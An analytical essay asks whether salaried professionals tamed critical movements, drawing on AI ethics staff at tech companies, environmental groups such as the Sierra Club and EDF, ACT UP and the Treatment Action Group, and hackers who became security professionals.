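Technology companies have hired people to work on the ethics of AI, and these employees depend on the company for a salary, not just an occasional fee. If company money weakens criticism, it should weaken theirs. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 such employees at eight companies between February and July 2023. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers, and they worked on problems such as unfair results for some groups of users.

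The staff could usually measure a problem but often could not get it fixed, because a fix, unlike a measurement, could delay a product. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, one scientist was brought in three months before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Another team built a fairness measure into the system its company used to test product changes, but getting engineers to act on it was a separate problem.

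Ethics staff therefore learned to present their concerns as matters of legal compliance or product quality, which product teams already cared about. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because problems that fit neither description rarely got attention. A harm that also annoys customers or may break a law is much more likely to be remedied than a harm to people who will never use the product.

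The staff did have some successes. At companies with more established programs, product teams had to document risks and pass an ethics review before a release, and reviewers could require essential changes. Some teams built company-wide tools for blocking harmful content. An outside critic could not have done this, which gives some support to Caplan's argument for working closely with industry. But the teams were insecure, and several of the people interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs.

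Elliott worried that paid ethicists would stop objecting. These interviews suggest a different problem, because many of the AI staff did object and the company could ignore them. Several also believed that product managers should make the final decision. They may have been sincerely modest about their own expertise, or they may have come to believe this after years without authority, and we can't tell which from an interview. The study also has no comparison group of independent critics, and the interviewees often did not know why product teams had accepted or rejected their advice. It describes companies in 2023, so it is better evidence of how these jobs began than of how they work now.

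In *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, an August 2026 essay in Biopolitical Philosophy, the philosopher Mich Ciurria argues that bioethicists lent respectability to wealthy people's plans for improving the human species, and that technology companies now hire AI ethicists to approve products they have already decided to build. Ciurria calls this "ethics washing", which means using ethicists to look more ethical without letting their conclusions affect what the company does. Elliott made a similar complaint in 2001, when he wrote that companies could use ethicists as "show dogs".

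Ciurria's main example is Google's ethics team. Timnit Gebru lost her job there after she refused to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it, although Google said she had resigned. The company fired her co-author Margaret Mitchell a couple of months later. These cases are good evidence that criticizing an employer's main product can put an ethicist's job at risk. But both women wrote the paper while Google was paying them, so the cases are poor evidence that a salary makes ethicists compliant. Their departures changed who remained on the team, and anyone who took a job there afterwards knew what had happened to Gebru and Mitchell.

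Ciurria's polemic is less convincing about the history. It treats the best-known defenders of human enhancement as typical of bioethics, and it does not show that they held their views because of money. Ciurria also assumes that technology companies can have no real interest in ethics, which doesn't fit the release reviews that Ahlawat and colleagues describe. A better test of ethics washing would compare what a company's ethics staff recommended with what the company released. Only the companies have those records, and like the drug companies, they have little reason to publish them.

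## Did paid staff change the goals of environmental groups?

Critics have long accused the large American environmental groups of being too soft, like the bioethicists who took company money, even though the groups got most of their funds from members and foundations. The critics say volunteers built a movement to defend places they loved, and then lawyers, lobbyists and fundraisers took it over and settled for less. But in the Sierra Club's most famous quarrel, unpaid directors made a deal with a power company and the salaried director opposed it.

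### From clubs to law offices

John Muir and others founded the Sierra Club in California in 1892, and for about its first sixty years it was a hiking club that defended wild land. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), by contrast, grew out of a lawsuit on Long Island, New York, in the 1960s. A lawyer and several scientists went to court to stop a county commission from spraying the insecticide DDT, which was harming birds, and in 1967 they founded EDF to bring more such cases. Most of them kept their other jobs at first.

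The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) paid its staff almost from its start in 1970. The Ford Foundation brought together established New York lawyers and recent Yale law graduates, funded the group's early work, and insisted that respected outside lawyers review the suits NRDC planned. The reviews gave the foundation some protection against embarrassing cases and gave the staff a reason to avoid them. But NRDC had never been a volunteer group, so its paid staff had no earlier volunteers' goals to change. Much of the movement professionalized this way, through new expert organizations founded alongside the old clubs.

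### Diablo Canyon and David Brower

David Brower became the Sierra Club's executive director in 1952. His illustrated books and combative campaigns helped turn the club into a national force, and membership rose from 12,346 in 1958 to 38,060 in 1966. *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985* (Schrepfer, 1992) describes the dispute that led to his downfall. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company had bought part of Nipomo Dunes, a stretch of California coast that the club wanted as a park, and planned to build a nuclear power plant there. William Siri, the club's president, was a biophysicist who thought nuclear power was safe and vital. He negotiated with the company, and in May 1966 he asked the club's directors to accept a plant at nearby Diablo Canyon if the company spared the dunes. They agreed nine to one, with two abstentions.

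Kathy Jackson, a local club leader, had helped Siri present the canyon to the directors as a "treeless slot". She had only walked along the coast at its mouth, and he had only flown over the area. Martin Litton, probably the only director who had seen the canyon, missed the meeting. He later showed colleagues his photographs and said that the canyon contained the largest coast live oak on record. Frederick Eissler, who had cast the only vote against, asked the club to send members an article on contamination from reactors. Siri refused because he thought few members knew enough science to judge it. Critics often complain that professional groups take this attitude toward members, but Siri was a volunteer.

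Brower had no clear view of nuclear power at the time of the vote, but he soon sided with the opponents. His critics on the board also complained that he ignored their orders, and the club had run up substantial debts. In the spring of 1969 members elected a slate of directors opposed to him, and he resigned. In Library of America's *An Archdruid's Exit*, an employee whom the club fired the next day recalls Brower announcing that he would start an organization to do what the Sierra Club wouldn't. But his successor, Michael McCloskey, writes in *Taking Over as Environmentalism Takes Off* (2005) that Brower promised not to set up a competing group and then founded Friends of the Earth that fall.

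Friends of the Earth took up newer issues such as genetic engineering and was more militant than the Sierra Club about nuclear power and economic growth. Many of their other positions matched, and Schrepfer thinks their similarities eventually mattered more than their differences. Brower later fell out with Friends of the Earth too, so his temperament probably explains part of his split with the Sierra Club. He could leave with his supporters and keep working on the same cause, which is harder in a movement with only one employer or donor.

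### What the professionals won

The Sierra Club grew from 79,000 members in February 1969 to 131,000 at the end of 1971, although some journalists had expected it to collapse without Brower. In the first six weeks after the new board took over, the club's representatives testified 19 times before congressional committees. McCloskey gave the lead testimony among the groups supporting the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of their proposals. He admits he did not foresee how useful this requirement would be in court.

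In 1969 McCloskey also persuaded the club to sue over a ski resort that Walt Disney's company planned at Mineral King, in the Sierra Nevada. In the 1940s, before it had an executive director, the club had agreed not to oppose a resort there. The Supreme Court ruled against the club in 1972 but accepted that damage to scenery and recreation could give people grounds to sue. Nobody built the resort, and the valley became part of a national park in 1978. The law groups also had successes. EDF's lawsuits helped push the new Environmental Protection Agency to ban most uses of DDT in 1972, and an NRDC suit later forced the agency to limit lead in the air.

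Paid staff were only partly responsible for the decade's laws. Students organized much of the first Earth Day, in April 1970, and the publicity around it made pollution a national issue. President Nixon feared that he would face Senator Edmund Muskie, an environmental champion, in the next election, and did not want Muskie to have the issue to himself. McCloskey says the club distrusted mass demonstrations and favored political persuasion, though it let its chapters take part in Earth Day. When he urged a crowd of 3,000 in Minnesota to commit to environmental work for life, he sensed that they would have preferred a "fire breather".

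Earth Day also broadened the Sierra Club's goals. The club had been concerned mostly with wild land, and it now added pollution, public health, energy, transport and population. McCloskey writes that the agenda grew "a hundredfold" almost overnight. He and the club's president, Phil Berry, chose this expansion deliberately. Older organizations such as the National Audubon Society embraced the new issues less eagerly, and the Izaak Walton League never embraced them.

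### The charges against the national groups

By the 1980s most large groups recruited by mail, and a member might do nothing more than send a yearly check. Groups that relied on this income had to keep members alarmed enough to renew, while their lobbyists had to stay on good terms with officials. Dave Foreman, who had lobbied for the Wilderness Society, thought groups working this way gave up too much wilderness. In 1980 he helped found Earth First!, a loose network whose members blocked logging roads and sometimes drove metal spikes into trees to deter loggers.

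Other critics objected to deals with companies. In 1990 EDF began helping McDonald's reduce its waste, and within months the company agreed to drop its foam hamburger boxes. Grassroots activists had campaigned against the boxes for years, and some resented the credit EDF received. Congress also created a market that year in permits to emit sulfur dioxide, a major cause of acid rain, and EDF helped design it. Opponents said companies were buying a right to pollute, but emissions fell sharply, at a lower cost than the government had forecast. In 1993 EDF and NRDC supported the North American Free Trade Agreement, while the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth opposed it. All four had professional staff, so salaries can't explain why only some of them compromised.

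The most serious charge came from activists in poor and non-white communities. In March 1990 the SouthWest Organizing Project, a community group in New Mexico, sent an open letter to the leading national organizations, known as the Group of Ten. The more than 100 signers accused the organizations of claiming to represent communities of color while employing few people from them and ignoring how conservation policies affected their livelihoods. They asked the organizations to raise the share of staff from those communities to 35–40%.

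The national groups employed very few non-white people in senior posts, and most had given low priority to toxic waste in poor neighborhoods. Professionalization probably made this harder to correct, since organizations hired from law schools and from one another. But the problem existed before the movement had paid staff, because the early conservation groups drew their members mostly from social elites.

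### Ordinary groups in North Carolina

These charges mostly concern a few famous organizations. Andrews and Edwards studied ordinary ones in *The Organizational Structure of Local Environmentalism*. They identified 738 environmental groups in North Carolina and surveyed a random sample in 2002 and 2003, of which 59.1% responded. They compared groups run entirely by volunteers with groups that had paid staff. In the table, scores for activities run from 0 to 1, and scores for beliefs run from 1 (a poor fit with the group's approach) to 5.

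| Average score | Volunteers only (74 groups) | Staff and volunteers (55) | Staff only (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycotts and direct action | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Lobbying state officials | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Party politics | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Belief in environmental justice | 3.42 | 2.96 | 3.75 |
| Belief that nature has value apart from human use | 3.70 | 3.13 | 3.53 |

Volunteer groups were no more confrontational than professional ones, as the small difference in the first row could easily be chance. Hardly any groups of any kind used boycotts or direct action. Volunteer groups did more in party politics, but Andrews and Edwards think tax rules probably explain that, because groups with staff usually had a tax-exempt status that restricts it. Environmental justice is the view that poor and minority communities suffer more from pollution and that policy should correct this.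 Groups with only paid staff supported it at least as strongly as volunteer groups did, which is evidence against the idea that paying staff leads groups to neglect it. However, a director can endorse environmental justice in an interview without the group spending any money on it.

The survey also can't show whether a group became milder after it hired staff, because it recorded each group only once. In a study that Andrews and Edwards cite, JoAnn Carmin used New York Times coverage from 1975 to 1990 to compare national and local groups, and found that the national ones took up new issues and tactics one to two years after the local ones. The professionals in Washington were therefore still following the grassroots.

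### Whether British groups were tamed

The best-known British case is Twyford Down, a protected landscape in southern England where the government was building a motorway in 1992. Friends of the Earth joined local campaigners and Earth First! activists in resisting the road. It withdrew from direct action after a court issued an injunction, because breaking the injunction would have bankrupted the organization. Younger activists saw this as betrayal. Many Friends of the Earth members turned the group's T-shirts inside out and kept protesting.

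*Environmental NGOs at a crossroads?* (Berny and Rootes, 2018) uses this case to explain how success constrains a group. Once an organization has money, property and employees, a court can take the money and the employees can lose their jobs, so it can't break the law in its own name, even if its members are as angry as before. Earth First! had nothing to confiscate, but it had trouble replacing activists who burned out. Its urban offshoot, Reclaim the Streets, disbanded after the press blamed it for property damage in London in 2000.

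Berny and Rootes conclude that the taming was real but exaggerated. Established groups gave protesters money, training and advice, then used the attention that protests attracted to press for new policies. Climate camps and Greenpeace actions against coal led the government to ban new coal-burning power stations unless they captured their carbon. Friends of the Earth won the Climate Change Act of 2008 mostly by conventional lobbying, in a political climate that the protests had helped create. Berny and Rootes chose these campaigns as illustrations, so these examples don't show how often such cooperation happened. They also thought direct action had become less prominent since the 1990s, but Extinction Rebellion began its protests in the same season their article appeared.

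### Where the money is

In *What's Different About the Environment?*, Hadden and Bush used a dataset of 1,660 international organizations covering 1953 to 2003 to test whether environmental groups are unusually close to governments. They concluded that environmental groups are not more institutionalized on average than groups working on other causes, although their data leave out ties to companies. Environmental groups reported slightly more contacts with intergovernmental bodies than other groups did, an average of 2.20 against 1.74. But they had the fewest formal consultative relationships of the six fields compared, 0.63 per group against 1.36 for groups promoting democracy.

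The distribution of money was much more unusual. Using American tax records, Hadden and Bush found that the richest 1% of international conservation groups held over 55% of their field's resources in 2012. The next most concentrated field was democracy promotion, at 12%. This may be because large organizations can manage nature reserves more cheaply per acre and afford the scientists that treaty negotiations require. But it means that a few boards decide which problems get attention, and a small group concerned about a neglected problem may first have to persuade them. A survey of typical groups, like the one in North Carolina, would not show this kind of power.

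### The failure of cap-and-trade

In 2007 EDF, NRDC and several other groups formed a partnership with large companies, including General Electric and Duke Energy, to draft a climate law. The law would set a falling limit on greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, much as they already did with sulfur dioxide. The House of Representatives passed a bill along these lines in June 2009, by 219 to 212. Senate leaders gave up on the legislation in July 2010 without holding a vote.

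The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the strategy in a 2013 report, *Naming the Problem*. She argued that the groups had bargained with executives and senators while neglecting to organize ordinary people, and had assumed that some Republicans would eventually join them. By then conservative donors and Tea Party activists were punishing Republicans who cooperated. Supporters of health care reform, by contrast, had built a coalition of unions and local groups that kept pressing Congress until it acted. Skocpol recommended a simpler plan that would return the money from permits to citizens, giving them a reason to defend it.

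Joseph Romm, a climate writer and former energy official, replied that Skocpol had let President Obama off too lightly. Obama put health care first and never made a comparable effort on climate. The comparison with health care has another weakness. Democrats passed the main health bill while they held 60 Senate seats, but several Democratic senators from coal and manufacturing states opposed limits on emissions. Strong local organizations might have changed those senators' minds, as Skocpol hoped, but would have taken years to build. Her criticism of the groups' distance from the public is persuasive even if no strategy could have won in 2010, but it is a criticism of their methods, not their goals. They had made many concessions to companies but were still trying to cut emissions.

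### How the environment became a party issue

Republicans had not always opposed such laws. In *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, traced the change through opinion polls and political history. In surveys he cites, the gap between the parties over environmental spending was about ten percentage points in the 1970s and had closed by the end of the 1980s. On similar questions, Gallup found a gap of 15 points in 1997 and more than 50 in 2021. A 2021 survey of 17 rich countries found no significant gap in seven of them, including Britain and France. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other country's.

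Heninger attributes this to particular people's choices. Environmentalists allied with Al Gore and other Democrats without also courting rising Republicans. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks promoted doubt about climate science, and he considers their choices more blameworthy than the environmentalists'. The Clinton administration also lost two fights over badly designed proposals. Its 1993 energy tax was full of exemptions, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries, although the Senate had voted unanimously against any such treaty.

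A mock peer review on LessWrong, *a review of why did environmentalism become partisan*, found "critical flaws" in Heninger's report and concluded that it should be rejected. The international comparison certainly supports his explanation less strongly than he suggests, because countries also differ in the size of their oil industries and in how politicians raise money. Individual choices therefore need not have been decisive. The comparison better supports the narrower point that professional staff alone don't make a cause partisan, since Britain and France have professional environmental groups too.

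Heninger thinks AI safety resembles environmentalism in the 1960s and draws lessons for it from that movement's history. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, he advises young movements to find allies in both parties and to watch for mission creep. He says a movement's goals will inevitably expand somewhat as people understand the problem better. But he objects to taking on the unrelated goals of political allies, because fewer people agree with a movement about the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict than about the environment alone.

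### The Sierra Club's crisis in 2025

The Sierra Club's expansion in 1970 was mostly of the kind Heninger accepts, since smog and pesticides damage the same natural world as dams. Critics say its recent expansion was not. During Donald Trump's first term, when donations were plentiful, its leaders took up racial justice, labor rights, gay rights and immigrant rights. A New York Times investigation in November 2025 reported that a group of the club's managers had written to the leadership in June that the club was "in a downward spiral". *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, drew on the investigation to argue that the club appeared to have destroyed itself.

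Dave Karpf, a political scientist on the club's board, disputes nearly all of this in *every generation gets to recreate* (2025). He says the club never stopped campaigning on climate and that reporters confused its internal personnel policies with its public campaigns. He blames the club's troubles on Trump's return to power and, above all, the pandemic. The club depends on trust between hundreds of staff and many volunteer leaders, and much of that trust eroded when their meetings moved to video calls. He also describes a director in the 1960s who dismissed Rachel Carson, the author of *Silent Spring*, as "some woman who is not a scientist" and thought work on pesticides would distract the club from wilderness.

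Karpf is defending an organization he helps to run, and his comparison with Carson doesn't settle whether immigrant rights belong on an environmental group's agenda. But he is right that an unhappy workplace and a lost mission are different problems. The club has also faced the opposite complaint. The Associated Press (2026) reported in February on a lawsuit by Pedro da Silva, who had directed a climate finance program at the club's foundation and alleged that racism inside it was hindering its mission.

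Unlike most advocacy groups, the Sierra Club has its members elect the board from among its volunteer leaders, so staff did not broaden the club's purpose on their own. Members who think the club has taken on too much can vote for different directors, as they did in 1969 when they voted against Brower.

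## Did AIDS activists keep their dissent when they became experts?

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, was a protest group that began in New York in March 1987. Like the Sierra Club, it gave ordinary members a vote, but within a few years some members had taught themselves so much about AIDS drug research that government scientists wanted their advice, while other members struggled to keep up with them. The self-taught members became lay experts, people without formal credentials whom specialists accept as competent. They kept attacking researchers and drug companies after gaining access to them, but they also adopted some of the researchers' standards, and in January 1992 the best known of them left ACT UP.

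### Learning the science

The New York group's lay experts worked mainly in its Treatment and Data Committee. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), a sociologist's history of AIDS research, describes how they started. Iris Long, who had been a pharmaceutical chemist for twenty years, taught the new recruits. Most of the others had little scientific training. Jim Eigo came from the arts. Mark Harrington had studied German critical theory and was writing scripts for a film company. He stayed up one night listing all the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members.

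Activists often began with the written plan for a trial that patients were being asked to join, then read about how the drug was supposed to work, how HIV copies itself and damages the immune system, and which committees decided what to test. They also went to scientific conferences and questioned sympathetic researchers.

Epstein describes four ways activists gained credibility, the first of which was knowing the vocabulary. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist, went to meetings with a Mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, and researchers expected her to know nothing. Once she could discuss the science, they felt obliged to answer her.

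Activists also claimed to represent patients. Researchers needed volunteers who would join a trial and follow its rules, and activists could tell them what patients would accept. Activists could also bring hundreds of angry people to a researcher's door. But their claim was weaker than it looked. A survey of 413 New York members found that 80% were men, 78% were white, and most did not have HIV. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, later admitted that she had represented activists, who were only a subset of people with AIDS.

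Their third method was to join a moral argument to a scientific one, which researchers had to answer even if they did not care about the moral one. Most people in the government's AIDS trials were white gay men. Activists said it was unfair to deny women, Black people and Latinos the chance to try new drugs, and that a trial without these groups could not show how well a drug would work for them.

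Finally, activists took sides in disputes that scientists were already having. Many researchers wanted the patients in a trial to be as alike as possible, so they turned away people who had unusual blood test results or were taking other medicines. Activists supported statisticians such as David Byar of the National Cancer Institute, who thought this was usually unnecessary. They reasoned that if researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, the other medicines would not bias the comparison, and doctors would learn how the drug worked in the people who would take it. In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles calling for broader entry rules, one by Byar and colleagues and one by a leading AIDS researcher. Cancer researchers already used many of these rules, so the activists' achievement was to get AIDS researchers to adopt them.

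### How they won the parallel track

The activists' most important early success concerned access to experimental drugs. In the first large AZT trial, about half the patients received a placebo. Some patients shared their pills to reduce the risk of getting only placebos, and others opened the capsules and tasted the powder, because AZT was bitter. Researchers and officials nevertheless wanted to keep experimental drugs scarce outside trials, because they feared that nobody would volunteer if they could get the drug elsewhere.

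In 1988 Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco treatment group Project Inform, told a meeting of infectious disease specialists that this policy was ruining their research. Desperate patients lied or paid bribes to get into trials, secretly took other drugs, and dropped out when they found out they were on a placebo. If patients could get the drug elsewhere, he argued, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the rules.

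Eigo and other New Yorkers turned this into a proposal called the parallel track. Once a drug had passed its first safety tests, researchers would start a larger trial to test whether it worked. Patients who could not join that trial, perhaps because they lived too far away or did not meet its entry rules, would meanwhile get the drug free.

ACT UP was protesting at the same time. In October 1988 more than a thousand people demonstrated at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, and about two weeks later a few activists met its officials with a short list of priorities. Larry Kramer, the playwright whose speech had led to ACT UP's founding, met Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, at an international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989. Kramer had publicly called Fauci "an incompetent idiot." Fauci had already heard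 Delaney's argument, and that month he surprised colleagues in Washington by announcing his support for the parallel track. He said it was unnecessary to "hold a gun to their heads" to get patients into trials.

Fauci later said that the policy had not hampered research. He was defending his own decision, but patients did keep enrolling, and researchers finished their trials. Activists needed technical knowledge to make the argument that persuaded him, and the demonstrations gave officials a reason to listen. This illustrates the case for combining insiders and outsiders, although the same people often did both jobs here.

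### Seats on the committees

Activists next wanted a say in which drugs the government tested. The AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), a network of researchers that Fauci's institute funded, made those decisions. In May 1990 a thousand people protested at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the institute's parent agency, and police arrested 82 of them. Fauci then opened the network's meetings and gave 22 community representatives seats on its committees, over the objections of many researchers. According to an account that Epstein cites, Fauci wanted the activists to tone down their rhetoric in return.

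There is some evidence that access made activists more cautious. A 2021 review in Gay City News reports that Harrington and David Barr, a lawyer on the treatment committee, urged ACT UP to stop women from protesting at a main session of the 1990 international AIDS conference, because the two men wanted to keep talking to the researchers. ACT UP voted to block the protest. The women replied that the science under discussion was invalid because it left out women.

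Access did not always have this effect. The same review describes how Harrington and his colleague Peter Staley accepted a good lunch from Burroughs Wellcome, which made AZT, and asked the company to lower the drug's price. When it didn't, activists got into its headquarters and later the New York Stock Exchange. Three days after the Stock Exchange protest, the company cut the price by 20%.

### The split of January 1992

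By 1991 members disagreed about whether to keep meeting officials. The men on the treatment committee met routinely with Fauci's institute, while some women in the New York group had needed a sit-in and repeated threats to get a single meeting. The women proposed that all members stop meeting government officials for six months. The treatment committee had spent years demanding seats on the research committees and had only just got them. In January 1992 its core members left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), a smaller organization without open membership.

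TAG's founders thought they had little choice. In *Former ACT UP/NY Scientific Wunderkind Denounces Movement As “Messianic Utopianism”*, a talk that TAG later published, Harrington recalls that they seemed to spend more time fighting other members than fighting AIDS. He compares early ACT UP to a religious movement, with Kramer as its prophet and a cure always just around the corner. When no cure came, he says, members began to question the committee's work. Barr recalls trying to run a democracy with 900 people in the room.

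Harrington's most serious charge is that some members tried to stop two important trials instead of improving them. One was ACTG 175, which compared AZT alone with other treatments. The other, ACTG 076, tested whether AZT would keep pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. He says two of the most dramatic discoveries of the 1990s would never have happened if the protesters had succeeded.

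The claim is well supported for 076. In early 1994 researchers announced that more than a quarter of the babies in the placebo group had HIV, compared with 8% of those whose mothers took AZT. Stopping the trial would have delayed a way to protect thousands of children. But the result doesn't resolve the protesters' objection that researchers who had mostly kept women out of trials were now studying them for the sake of their fetuses. A lower infection rate in babies doesn't show that the mothers received good care. Changing the trial would have been a better response to that objection than stopping it, as Harrington suggests.

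The women also had critics outside the treatment committee. Most of the protesters against the 076 trial were white, and several Black women who helped run it denounced them at a meeting. Some Black and Latino community representatives then called ACT UP racist.

The other side's account of the split comes mainly from Maxine Wolfe, a veteran feminist organizer, and Sarah Schulman, a member who wrote a history of the New York group. According to the Schneps Media review, Wolfe thought TAG's founders were self-serving and had betrayed ACT UP by separating medicine from politics. About a third of ACT UP's members had no health insurance, so a better drug might do them little good. Moisés Agosto, who admired the committee's leaders, concluded that they had little interest in getting care to poor and neglected communities, though he later worked with TAG. Robert Vázquez-Pacheco, who is Black and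 Puerto Rican, accepted an invitation to join TAG and found it unfriendly.

Women in ACT UP also had to protest for four years to get the government to change its definition of AIDS. The old definition left out illnesses that HIV causes in women, such as cervical cancer, so many sick women could not claim disability benefits. By 2001 all but one of ACT UP's HIV-positive women had died.

Schulman says she never took a side in the split, although she thinks it marked the start of ACT UP's decline. She sympathizes with the women's frustration, but she doubts that ACT UP could have won as much on treatment if its negotiators had not been educated white men, because officials and executives were readier to listen to people like themselves. If she is right, the committee owed its access only partly to its skill, and members from other backgrounds who studied just as hard could not count on the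 same access.

### What TAG did with its expertise

The Treatment Action Group (TAG) kept protesting after the split. According to the timeline on its website, eight members chained themselves to trucks outside Astra Pharmaceuticals in Massachusetts five days later to protest the price of foscarnet, a drug for an eye infection that can blind people with AIDS. A year later, TAG joined ACT UP in threatening to boycott Hoffman-LaRoche, which was holding back a promising drug.

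TAG's members also did work that a large protest group would have found difficult. Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves read every NIH grant for AIDS research and published a critique in July 1992, arguing that the agency's AIDS program lacked a coherent plan. Senator Ted Kennedy used their report as the basis for a law that strengthened the agency's central AIDS office.

In June 1993 TAG's members used their expertise to challenge a leading researcher. Margaret Fischl was presenting ACTG 155, a trial of the drugs AZT and ddC, at a conference in Berlin. Of the patients who took both drugs, 39% had become seriously ill or died, compared with 42% on AZT alone and 43% on ddC alone, differences small enough to be due to chance. Fischl emphasized a group of healthier patients who seemed to benefit from the combination. Barr objected that she had designed the trial to compare all the patients, and that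 comparison had found no difference. "You have staked your career on these drugs," he shouted. "I have staked my life." Someone who had not learned statistics would have had trouble explaining what was wrong with her conclusion.

### Second thoughts about fast approval

TAG changed its mind most about how quickly the FDA should approve drugs. Trials that measure deaths can take years, so in 1991 activists helped persuade the agency's advisers to rely on an earlier sign that a drug was working, a rise in T cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The FDA approved ddI that year partly on this evidence. In 1992 it approved ddC, for use with AZT, under a new rule called accelerated approval, which let companies sell a drug while they carried out further studies.

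Then the evidence for T-cell counts weakened. In April 1993 European researchers reported early results from Concorde, a trial in people who had HIV but no symptoms. One group of 877 began taking AZT at once. The other 872 took a placebo and were to start AZT if they became ill, though many started earlier. The first group had higher T-cell counts, but survival after three years was about the same, at 92% in the first group and 93% in the second. In ACTG 155, patients on the combination had also gained more T cells without living longer.

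In 1994 TAG told the FDA that accelerated approval might be rewarding companies for making more mediocre drugs like AZT, and that some companies were avoiding the required follow-up studies, but it did not ask the agency to end the program. For saquinavir, a new kind of drug from Hoffman-LaRoche, TAG wanted a trial with thousands of patients, and free access for others in the meantime. Activists in San Francisco were dismayed. G'dali Braverman thought the New Yorkers had begun to think like scientists and were losing sight of patients who needed a drug right away. Lein said that, unlike her, they didn't have to answer hotline calls from those patients. TAG's members replied that many of them had HIV themselves.

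Learning explains TAG's change better than capture by drug companies does. The change followed two large trials with disappointing results, and Barr had also been nervous about the evidence for ddI in 1991, before TAG existed. If drug companies had captured TAG, it should have moved closer to what they wanted, but it opposed Hoffman-LaRoche's effort to get quick approval for saquinavir based on a single 24-week study. TAG had also accepted small donations from Burroughs Wellcome, and Staley had faced a hostile debate in ACT UP about asking companies for research money. TAG still attacked the evidence for a treatment that included Burroughs Wellcome's own drug.

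The influence of researchers is harder to rule out, since activists learned partly from them what counts as good evidence. Some of what they learned was useful. In 1988 ACT UP wanted the government to declare placebo trials unethical, but by 1991 Eigo accepted that a short one was sometimes the fastest way to answer an important question. Garance Franke-Ruta, who joined ACT UP at 17 and later belonged to TAG, also saw a drawback. She said early members didn't know what was impossible, so they demanded it and sometimes got it, but they felt able to ask for less as they learned more.

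A drug that clearly worked could sometimes meet a high standard of proof. In early 1996 the FDA gave full approval to ritonavir, a drug of the same type as saquinavir, after a trial of 1,090 patients in which 4.8% of those taking it died, compared with 8.4% on a placebo. But in 1994 nobody could promise patients that such a drug was coming, and many of them could not wait for one.

TAG did narrow its purpose to drugs and research, and left most of the fight over insurance and poverty to others. Its founders chose this narrower aim openly and quit ACT UP to pursue it, so this wasn't mission drift. Wolfe objected to the choice itself.

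### Why ACT UP declined

The Advocate's *Why ACT UP Mattered* cites Schulman's estimate that 500 to 700 people came to the New York group's weekly meetings at its height. Losing the treatment committee probably hurt the movement, but leaders also kept dying, and many other members were exhausted. In late 1991, shortly before the split, a new group of drugs that had looked promising in the laboratory failed in patients. The remaining research questions were also hard to explain on a leaflet, and activists who now knew the researchers found it harder to call them murderers.

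Other chapters broke up over similar disagreements. The San Francisco chapter split in 1990, after many new members joined. One side, mostly white gay men with HIV, wanted to focus on getting drugs to patients, while the other also wanted to fight racism, sexism and unequal health care. The Chicago and Portland chapters soon split too.

The Los Angeles chapter, founded in December 1987, is a useful comparison because it had no departure as famous as TAG's. According to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, it stood out for its women leaders and for its work on the rights of women and prisoners and on the county's AIDS ward. It therefore had much of the breadth that Wolfe accused TAG's founders of abandoning, but it still declined. The sociologist Benita Roth's history, *The Life and Death of ACT UP/LA*, dates its demobilization from 1992 to 1997, and the chapter had closed by the end of that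 period. The New York group still exists, though Watermark's *Benita Roth explores the rise of the ACT UP/LA during the ’80s* calls it much quieter than it was.

Evidently a chapter could fade without losing its scientists to a rival organization, as Los Angeles did despite its broad agenda. But Los Angeles had its own quarrels over race and gender, and its own divide between insiders and outsiders, to which Roth devotes a book chapter. It also faced the same deaths and failed drugs as New York. Its history makes the founding of TAG look less decisive, but we can't tell from it how long the New York group would have kept drawing crowds if the treatment committee had stayed.

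## What did hackers give up to become security professionals?

In the early 1990s, the American government, companies and newspapers mostly treated hackers as criminals. By 2002 Microsoft was recruiting them. Like the AIDS activists, these hackers were lay experts, but they also had to persuade employers that they were safe to hire. They had made their names partly by embarrassing software companies in public, and once such companies were paying them, they could lose their jobs for doing it.

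### How hackers became employable

*Wearing Many Hats* (Goerzen and Coleman, 2022) draws on archives and dozens of interviews to explain how hackers became security professionals. It begins with hackers who published the software flaws they found, which hackers had previously mostly traded among themselves. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could describe a flaw and discuss how to fix it. The official alternative was a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which processed each report before issuing an often vague advisory.

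In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman describe how NASA staff, university administrators and underground hackers soon began answering one another on the Bugtraq mailing list. Readers could judge a hacker by the quality of a post. Contributors came to think of themselves as "security researchers", and some who wanted careers began to sign their real names.

Hackers also learned to work with journalists. Companies often dismissed a reported flaw as theoretical, so some hackers released programs that anyone could see working. In 1998 the Cult of the Dead Cow, a group whose motto was "Global domination through media saturation," released a program for controlling Windows computers remotely. When Microsoft criticized the release, the group issued a "morality alert" inviting the public to decide which of them was behaving worse.

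Microsoft was the hackers' favorite target. In 1997 a programmer showed that Windows NT, which Microsoft marketed as secure, protected passwords poorly. Microsoft denied that this was a flaw. That summer some of its employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of their loudest critics. One critic called the dinner a "good first effort". Another, Peiter Zatko, said he had wanted to walk out after seven minutes. The attacks continued for years, and in 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority. Microsoft then adopted a policy that one hacker summed up as "If you can't beat them, hire them." It hired Window Snyder, from the Boston hacker scene, who started a company conference for hackers.

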